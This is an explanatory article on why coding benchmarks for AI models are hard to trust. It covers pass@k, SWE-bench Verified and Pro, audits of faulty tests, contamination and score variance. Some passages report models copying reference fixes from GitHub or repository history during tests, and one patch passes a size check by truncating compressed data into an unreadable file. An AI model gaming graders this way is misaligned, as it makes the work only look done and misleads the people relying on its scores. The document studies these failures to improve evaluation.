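# Why evaluating AI coding ability is hard: subjective rubrics, quantitative scores and benchmark contamination

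## How coding tests are built and graded

Researchers, companies and governments usually use benchmarks to measure how well large language models write code from instructions in ordinary language. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, so people can use it to compare models. Most coding benchmarks use automatic grading. Each task comes with hidden tests, which are short programs the model does not see that run its code and check the code's behaviour. The main score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which the model's code passes every hidden test. Other benchmarks rely on the judgement of people or a second model, and some combine judgement with tests.

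Coding scores inform decisions by both AI developers and buyers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a coding benchmark as one way to track whether a model can act autonomously, as part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risk. In July 2026 the company wrote, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that such results inform its deployment and safety decisions. Laboratories have also begun to discuss pausing development when a measurement reaches a set limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, weighs using pretraining loss for that purpose, but laboratories measure it before the stage of training that teaches a model to write code, so coding ability needs a separate measure. Among buyers, a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*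 (2026) found that external benchmark scores had become a routine input to choosing a model.

### Short functions and pass@k

Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because many different programs can do the same job and, in their samples, incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones. They proposed running the code against tests instead, as programmers do, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP, from the same year, contains roughly 1,000 crowd-sourced problems for beginners.

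A model asked twice for the same function may write two different ones, so a single attempt is a noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues therefore reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. For each problem they generated n attempts, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

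If 3 of 10 attempts at a problem pass (n = 10, c = 3), pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of attempts that passed. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵ gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues showed that this estimate is biased.

Pass@k scores depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher score relies on the benchmark's own tests to pick out a working attempt. A programmer who asks for one answer gets a result closer to pass@1, which the benchmarks below also report as their pass rate.

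### One task from issue to score

HumanEval problems need only a few lines of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its problems from real software projects on GitHub, the site that hosts much open-source code. A project's files and their history form a repository. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. Someone writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and submits it as a pull request. A project maintainer then decides whether to accept it.

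Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also threw out tasks whose tests called functions that the fix had introduced, since nobody could guess those names from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

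One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx formats the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the setting `napoleon.use_param` is on. A model under test received the issue text and the files edited in the gold patch, which is the human-written change that resolved the issue. Having the files made the task easier, since a programmer would first have to find them. The model did not receive the gold patch itself or the tests.

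The model returned a patch that edited the right function. To grade it, the benchmark's software restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. These fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether anything else has broken. In the Sphinx case, the model's patch behaved as though the setting were always on, whereas the gold patch checks the setting first. The model scored zero on the task because its patch failed a test that generates documentation with the setting off.

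Grading is all or nothing. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older feature scores the same as a patch that does nothing or one too badly formatted to apply. The evidence for each score can also be thin. The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so a single test often determines whether the issue counts as resolved.

The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose the files for it. Models now usually work as agents, reading files, running commands and editing code in steps. A harness is the software that supplies their tools, instructions and limits during the test. Because a score depends on both the model and the harness, the SWE-bench website keeps one leaderboard for whole systems of any design and another for comparing the models themselves.

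### Verified and Pro

Tests written for one pull request are often poorly suited to grading other solutions. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they had missed something. The project's contributors decided to deprecate the argument, and the hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording they settled on while discussing the pull request. OpenAI gives this as an example of a task that a model could hardly pass, however well it programmed.

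To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to inspect 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings and dropped any task with a 2 or a 3, along with tasks that had other serious faults. This removed 68.3% of the sample, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024.

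GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Part of that increase could come from easier tasks, because the filtering also shifted the mix towards quick fixes. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the discarded tasks had been impossible rather than merely hard.

The remaining tasks were a fairly narrow sample of programming. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% of the tasks were bug fixes. The annotators estimated that about nine in ten would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Verified scores were nonetheless standard in model announcements until OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026.

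Its intended successor was SWE-Bench Pro, built at the data company Scale AI (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public tasks, 276 from start-ups' private code, and 858 that Scale keeps back to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The public tasks span Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Every gold patch changes at least ten lines, and the average patch changes 107 lines across four files.

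Deng and colleagues tried to prevent failures like the scikit-learn one by giving the model more information. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements drawn from what the tests check, along with the names of any new functions or classes that the tests would call. The added details make the grading fairer, but they also settle much of what a vague request means, and working that out is a large part of a programmer's job.

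GPT-5 has received very different scores on Pro's public tasks. Scale Labs, the company's research site, listed it at 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. The paper's results table lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the same tasks, at its high reasoning setting and with the same harness, SWE-Agent. OpenAI later described scores on Pro as rising from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Because it started from the lower figure, some of that rise may reflect test settings rather than better models.

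### Grading by judgement

Code can pass every test and still be slow, hard to read or awkward to extend. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, noting that model-written code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) adds that test-based scores depend on the quality of the tests and cover only code that can run. The alternatives it describes are assessment by people and by a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work.

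A judge may give an overall impression, choose the better of two answers, or use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. For the Sphinx task, a rubric might give points for respecting the user's setting, reusing the function that already formats ordinary parameters, and leaving unrelated code alone. Hidden tests can check the first criterion, but a judge has to read the code to assess the other two.

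The grading method can change which model ranks higher. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from Snorkel AI, reports a "basic solve" rate and a "tasteful solve" rate. The tasteful rate also depends on a model judge's verdict on taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on basic solves, 56.8% to 39.8%, but behind it on tasteful solves, 15.9% to 25.0%. This reversal is informative only if the judge is consistent. Within the month, Snorkel AI (2026) had moved to a panel of models to reduce the variance in its judging.

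### How grading errors enter a score

A grader, whether a set of tests or a judge with a pass mark, can reject a sound patch (a false fail) or accept a wrong or incomplete one (a false pass). OpenAI found both errors in SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests require details that the task never mentions and others check too little of the requested feature.

Let true success be the share of tasks for which a model writes a sound patch. The false-fail rate is the share of those sound patches that the grader rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of unsound patches that it accepts. Then

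observed score = true success × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true success) × false-pass rate

Suppose one model writes sound patches for 60% of tasks and another for 45%. If the grader wrongly rejects 25% of sound patches and wrongly accepts 10% of unsound ones for both models, they score 49% and about 39%. The gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to just under 10. When both models face the same error rates, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two rates.

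Error rates need not be equal, however. In this invented case they differ between the models:

| | True success | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 25% | 5% | 47.0% |
| Model B | 45% | 10% | 12% | 47.1% |

Two models could tie on a leaderboard for different reasons. Model A might solve problems in its own way and fail tests that expect the structure of the human fix, while Model B might focus on what such tests usually check and neglect the rest.

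We can apply the identity only if someone can tell which patches are sound. This is often possible for a simple bug. But a patch may fix the bug and still be rejected by the project's maintainers, and whether it counts as a true success depends on what the score is supposed to predict.

### Contamination

Contamination is a model's access, in training or during the test, to benchmark material it should not have had. It was already a concern when Chen and colleagues created HumanEval. They wrote its problems by hand because the public code they trained their models on already contained solutions to many existing exercises. Benchmarks made from GitHub are more exposed because the issue, the gold patch and the tests are all public before the benchmark exists. Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which place conditions on reuse, because they expected companies to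 keep such code out of their training data. The licences are a legal deterrent, but anyone can still copy the code.

Models may also find answers during the test, a separate problem with more direct remedies. A repository's history can include the fix that the model is supposed to write. When the research group Epoch AI runs Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes all history dated after the issue. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

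Whether a model saw the material in training, whether it remembers it, and whether that changed its score are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A model may have seen a patch once among billions of files and retained nothing, or it may remember a patch that it could have written anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the gold patch for a Django task in which usernames could wrongly end with a line break. The whole fix replaces `$` with `\Z` in two search patterns. A programmer who knows the difference between those symbols would write the same thing, so a matching patch is poor evidence of memory, and a model that did remember it may have gained nothing. In the scikit-learn task, by contrast, a model that remembered the exact wording of the warning could pass, while an equally able model without that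 memory would almost certainly fail. In the terms of the identity, memory would have lowered the first model's false-fail rate without changing its true ability.

In an early check for contamination, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' scores on tasks from before 2023 with their scores on later tasks, which the models were less likely to have seen. Most models did about equally well on both. Claude 2, for instance, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The researchers took this as a sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code. But the models solved so few tasks in either group that the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect.

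## Audits of tests and task descriptions

Researchers audit a benchmark task by task, comparing the description the model received with the hidden tests and the gold patch. They check whether a correct patch could fail or an incorrect one could pass. An audit can show that a task is flawed, but it cannot measure a model's ability because it doesn't show how the model would have done on a fair version of the task. The findings also depend on which tasks the auditors read. If they begin with tasks that models failed, they will mainly find tests that are too strict.

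### Strict tests in SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the top score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, serious enough to make a task extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. The tests in 35.5% of the tasks required particular implementation details and so rejected many working patches. The tests in another 18.8% checked behaviour that the description did not mention. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

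One of the strict tests comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had filed an issue saying that pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignored type hints, the optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, although the issue never mentions it. If a patch reads type hints correctly but gives the helper another name, Python stops with an error while loading the test file, and none of the tests in it can run. The task had passed both SWE-bench's original filter for such names and the later screening for Verified.

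In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. The task concerns the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, as in `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. The task description contains only this complaint. But the pull request that fixed it also closed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime, and its tests cover all three changes. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

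The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 selected tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500 in Verified. If the reviewers were right, at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed, since they did not read the other 362 tasks. Applying 59.4% to those would be a mistake, because o3 presumably solved most of them reliably, which it couldn't do if their tests were impossible to satisfy. Some of those tests may have the opposite flaw and accept wrong patches, but reviewing tasks that the model failed would be unlikely to reveal this.

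In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower share of flawed tasks, between 5% and 10%. They started from 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, checked 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate held for all 85 tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two entries had solved, the share would be 10%.

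Brand and Denain found flaws in 35% of the tasks they reviewed, compared with 59.4% in OpenAI's audit. Their lower figure is surprising because they meant to be severe and reviewed only tasks that no leading system could solve, while OpenAI reviewed a broader group. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI probably found more flaws because it had more reviewers. Six or more people read each task, and any of them could raise a problem. Epoch AI, which published the lower estimate, now labels Verified "Flawed" on its benchmark page.

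The 82 flawed tasks would limit scores on Verified to 83.6% only if no model could pass them, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The company took this as an early sign that the model remembered material from training.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The next day *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, advised against the switch. It reported the results of using Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. Many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests enforced a bug. In flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, the operator "is not one of" originally worked like "is one of". The project later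 fixed this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests. Those tests require the answer "false" when the operator checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so a correct patch would fail.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of its own. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks. In one, agents repeatedly explored each task's repository, ran tests and studied the failed attempts before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

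The reviewers sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details of implementation that the description leaves open, as in the pylint task.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out something that the tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer, as in the sympy task.
- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
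- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

OpenAI gives an example of a misleading description. The task is to turn table-of-contents entries into formatted text. The description specifies the format down to single characters, and its examples begin with one space. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lax tests. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Based on both reviews, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made in February.

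### How models passed broken tasks

The best result on Pro at the time was 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks, which is more than the number judged sound. OpenAI's agents and researcher judged 531 tasks sound, and its engineers judged 482 sound. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the first count, or 105 by the second.

Lax tests explain part of this, since they make a task easier to pass. But the agents' review found only about 30 tasks with lax tests, and the engineers found about 69. Even if the top model passed all of them, at least 26 passes would remain unexplained on the lower count and 36 on the higher.

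A model can also guess what a strict test requires. Programmers pick up a project's habits from the surrounding code, and OpenAI conceded that some models might come up with the name `get_annotation` unprompted. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), who repaired the benchmark at Scale AI and the start-up Reflection AI, give direct evidence in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They looked back at 27 tasks whose instructions they had corrected. Before the correction, every model and harness they tried had failed the same 18 tasks, but each of the other nine had been passed by at least one of them despite the faulty instructions.

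Copying may explain more than guessing does. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. They also cite another team's repair of Pro, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Either loss is large enough to account for the 105 unexplained passes, but it is unclear whether copying caused them, because OpenAI did not name the model that scored 80.3% or state whether it could reach GitHub. Memorization during training could have had the same effect, although OpenAI had found fewer signs of it in Pro than in Verified.

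Finally, the audit may have marked sound tasks as flawed. That would fully explain the puzzle only if at least 56 of the 200 tasks in the lower count were sound, an error rate of 28%. Automated audits do make errors at a similar rate. Engineers who checked the 200 tasks flagged by the audits for V2 rejected the complaint in 45 cases. But people had already reviewed all the tasks in OpenAI's counts, so errors there should be less common, and I don't expect them to explain more than a modest share of the puzzle.

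Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI published a few examples from each audit but no list of labels for individual tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excluded flawed Pro tasks from its tests but accepted only published evidence about particular tasks. As a result, only one of its 113 exclusions is based on OpenAI's audit. The other 112 are based on an audit whose results another researcher had made public.

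### Repairing the descriptions

Dan and colleagues tried to fix Pro's bad tasks as well as count them. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that model-based audits had flagged. The description had to state any behaviour that the gold patch added and a hidden test checked, but not how the gold patch achieved it. If the tests were at fault, the engineers normally discarded the task instead of rewriting the tests. To check each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new description. The repair was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

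One repaired task asks for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the old instructions led models to report the folder name, "Sample.app", but the hidden test requires "Sample", and no model had passed. After a mention of removing the ".app" ending was added to the description, all five systems the researchers tried solved the task.

Other failures came from the grading software, not from the description or the tests' standards. In a flipt task, every correct patch has to update a sample configuration file, and the hidden tests come with their own edit to the same file. The old grading software could not apply that edit on top of the model's, so it failed patches without properly testing them. Faults of this kind caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3.

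In all, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. That is twice OpenAI's share, but 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop the software from running a whole project's tests when it needed a few. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of test-writing ability, provides one more count. Its authors had a model score the quality of each Pro task's tests and kept the 461 tasks that reached 80 points out of 100. The number of "flawed" tasks in Pro depends heavily on where the auditors set the bar:

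| Source | Tasks set aside or changed, of 731 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | Published evidence against the particular task |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | Judged broken |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | Judged broken |
| *SWEPatchTest* | 270 | Quality score below 80 |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | Any repair specific to the task, or removal |

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain in V2, failing four. Newer models explain some of the rise from 80.3%, but the repairs clearly mattered too. Dan and colleagues conclude that small differences among the strongest systems on V2 are not differences in ability. Earlier comparisons near the top of Pro need the same caution, because a difference of a few points could easily have come from faulty tasks.

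A fuller description can also make a task easier than it should be. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) points out that a higher pass rate doesn't show whether the added hints removed guesswork or gave away part of the solution. Some of SWE-Bench Pro's original descriptions already gave away part of the solution. One specified which block of code to change around a named decryption function. The repaired version states only which error the program must report when decryption fails. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* makes the same criticism, citing requirements that spell out details of the gold patch no test checks.

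But some tasks are practically impossible without such additions. *InfraDev* (2026) tests models on changes to the software that trains and runs large AI models. Given the original pull-request descriptions for one project, Megatron-LM, neither GPT-6 Sol nor DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a single task. With rewritten descriptions that named the required interfaces, the best pass rate was 52.6%. The zero scores are therefore very weak evidence about either model's programming ability. Because such rewriting changes the task, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats working from an original issue and working from a curated specification as separate conditions, and asks benchmark makers to report where added requirements came from. It also cites an earlier inspection of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, which found that 10% of its 300 tasks lacked information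 needed for a solution.

### Wrong patches that pass

Strict tests and sparse task descriptions lower scores. To find errors that raise scores, researchers run additional tests on patches that have already passed. *UTBoost* (2025) did this for SWE-bench with tests generated by a language model, and identified 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests. Across the SWE-bench versions it examined, it found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted.

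Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively in *SWE-ABS*. Their software first finds the lines of code that a gold patch affects and has a model write tests for any of those lines that the existing tests never run. It then has the model write "mutants", altered versions of the gold patch that look plausible and pass the current tests but contain a mistake. Three models vote on whether each mutant behaves differently from the gold patch. For each faulty mutant that survives, the software generates a test to catch it.

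Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. On a sample of 150 tasks from Pro, scores fell by 16.5 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 14.6 points on Verified. Pro was much harder for models at the time, so a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how thorough its tests are.

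The added tests can themselves be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks, or 10.6%, had tests that required some peculiarity of the gold patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks altogether reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

The paper's leading example is also debatable. The task, from a Django issue, is to change how the framework passes a database password to PostgreSQL. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches do not, so they fail if someone has stored the password as a number. A reviewer could reasonably call this omission minor, because the issue as the paper summarises it covers only the new way of passing the password, though a careful programmer might well add the conversion.

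*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower standard, rejecting a passing patch only if it violates a requirement that the task description states or implies. A model compares the patch with the description, looks for a possible violation, and writes a test that the gold patch must pass and the patch under review must fail. A second agent then checks that the description requires the tested behaviour, without basing its decision on the gold patch. On Verified, this procedure rejected 61 of 805 passing attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol (7.6%).

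*SWE-Proof* (2026) ran new tests on models' patches and counted a patch as wrong if it failed any test that the gold patch passed. By this standard, 26.8% of the patches that had passed every SWE-bench Verified test were wrong.

| Source of the added tests | Passing patches rejected on Verified | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, as rerun by Yu and colleagues | 1.0% | Fails additional model-written tests |
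| Yao and colleagues | 7.6% | Violates a requirement of the description |
| Yu and colleagues | 19.8% | Fails tests aimed at untested code and plausible mistakes |
| *SWE-Proof* | 26.8% | Differs from the gold patch on a new test |

The patches came from different systems, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but much of the spread probably reflects what each team counted as wrong. A patch can behave differently from the gold patch on an unusual input without being wrong if the issue never said what should happen. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared the behavior of models' patches with that of gold patches. Its reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined as incorrect, and could not judge most of the rest. So 26.8% is best read as an upper estimate, and 7.6% as nearer the share of patches that fail to do what the task asked.

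*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a bad patch passes a plausible test written for the same issue. A model wrote both a patch and a test for each of 449 tasks drawn from Verified. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-4o the share was 33.0%. Because these patches failed the benchmark's tests, they are not false passes in its scores.

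Letting the model revise its work made little difference. Claude got 22 more patches through the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the real tests for the issue, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke older features. This is a good reason to hide the tests and to keep pass-to-pass tests in the grade.

### The DeepSWE audit

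In May 2026 the company Datacurve published figures for how often Pro's tests pass wrong solutions and how often they fail correct ones. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a commercial interest in finding Pro's grading poor. DeepSWE's tasks are original, its gold patches average 668 lines, and its tests are handwritten.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A model judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. Judged this way, Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve's own site gives 8% and 25% for Pro. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

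Random selection is an advantage over OpenAI's audits, which concentrated on suspicious tasks, but thirty tasks is a small sample. The design allows for 900 attempts per benchmark, but the same tests grade every attempt at a task, so a few bad tasks can change the overall rate considerably. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Pro's scores. If tests reject 24% of sound patches, a model that writes a sound patch for every task would score 76%, and a weaker model would score less, yet the best reported score was already 80.3%. Either the rates in the sample were too high for the benchmark as a whole, or they did not apply to the top model, which may have copied fixes or been better at guessing what the tests checked for.

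Later work gives mixed support to the claims for DeepSWE. *SWEPatchTest* found that 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks met its quality threshold, compared with 63% of Pro's. But when Yao and colleagues examined patches, they rejected 1,240 of 2,848 passing attempts on DeepSWE (43.5%), lowering the overall pass rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. On Pro, they rejected 29.2% of passing attempts. The rejected DeepSWE attempts make up a fifth of all attempts on the benchmark, so the rejection rate is far above Datacurve's 0.3% whether it is calculated from passing attempts or all attempts.

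Part of the explanation may be that longer tasks contain more requirements, and missing one is enough for rejection. It is also hard to foresee a model's mistakes by reading the task. On DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, Yao and colleagues had a model write extra tests before it saw any patches. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the attempts that the full procedure rejected. Most of Pro's auditors read only descriptions and tests when they looked for low coverage, so they probably missed many false passes too.

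Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. One DeepSWE task requires compressed snapshots of a program's state, and a test checks that one snapshot is smaller than another. A model's patch passed this test by cutting bytes off the end of the compressed data, which left a file that no program could unpack. Other verdicts depend on how one reads the task description. A version of the procedure that saves work by reusing each new test on every attempt at the task rejected 64.0% of DeepSWE's passing attempts, compared with 43.5% for the full procedure. Only about half of its rejections matched those of the full procedure. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to descriptions that left the required behaviour unclear.

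## Repeated runs under different settings

Scores can mislead even when the tasks are sound, because a model run twice on the same benchmark will usually get two different scores. FrontierBench v0.1 has 74 hard tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 37.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports 34.4%. The lower figure appears to come from a separate evaluation by Harbor, whose software many researchers use to run such tests.

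Scores vary by chance, but they also depend on settings evaluators choose: the harness, the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts), the limits on time and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), the machine, and the number of attempts per task.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the programming that people might want done, and another sample would give another score. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the score has a standard error of

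√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. With 50 tasks the margin would be 11 points, and very small private benchmarks have even wider margins.

The formula treats the tasks as independent. A large share of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django, so a model that is good at Django gains on many of them at once, and the true margin is wider than 3.5 points. The formula also doesn't account for faulty tests, which shift scores.

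### Running the same model again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies between runs with identical settings. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token) and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

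Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model pick the most likely token every time, but the scores still varied, partly because of rounding and how servers group requests. In one task, on Django's `Paginator` class, two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked only in the file it had guessed, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

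Some newer models score more consistently across runs. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend web applications over ten successive requests, repeated its full evaluation three times for several commercial models. On its scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The grades of those last two models differed by 0.001, far less than either model's standard deviation.

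Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. Those runs would show only which system does better on these 500 tasks, because repetition averages out the chance variation between attempts but not the effect of which tasks happen to be in the benchmark.

In their results, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. By the formula above, a single run has a standard error of 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs, or 5,000 attempts, would reduce that only to about 1.9 points. A single run on 1,000 tasks of the same kind would reduce it to 1.5 points with a fifth of the attempts.

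Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts late flights. A larger model beat a smaller one by 7.1 standard errors, which normally leaves no doubt. But the test flights were all from 2006. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from 2007, two thirds of the agents' improvement over the starting code disappeared, and the larger model's lead shrank.

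Published margins of error sometimes don't reflect this limit. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran each model three times on 284 tasks and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 43.5% plus or minus 3.3 points. That margin assumes the 852 attempts are independent, but three attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the margin would be 5.8 points. The right margin lies between the two.

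For someone who needs a reliable agent, repeated attempts can also measure the share of tasks that a model solves every time, which is a stricter counterpart to pass@k. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, DeepSWE-preview (a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% on Verified, but it solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts.

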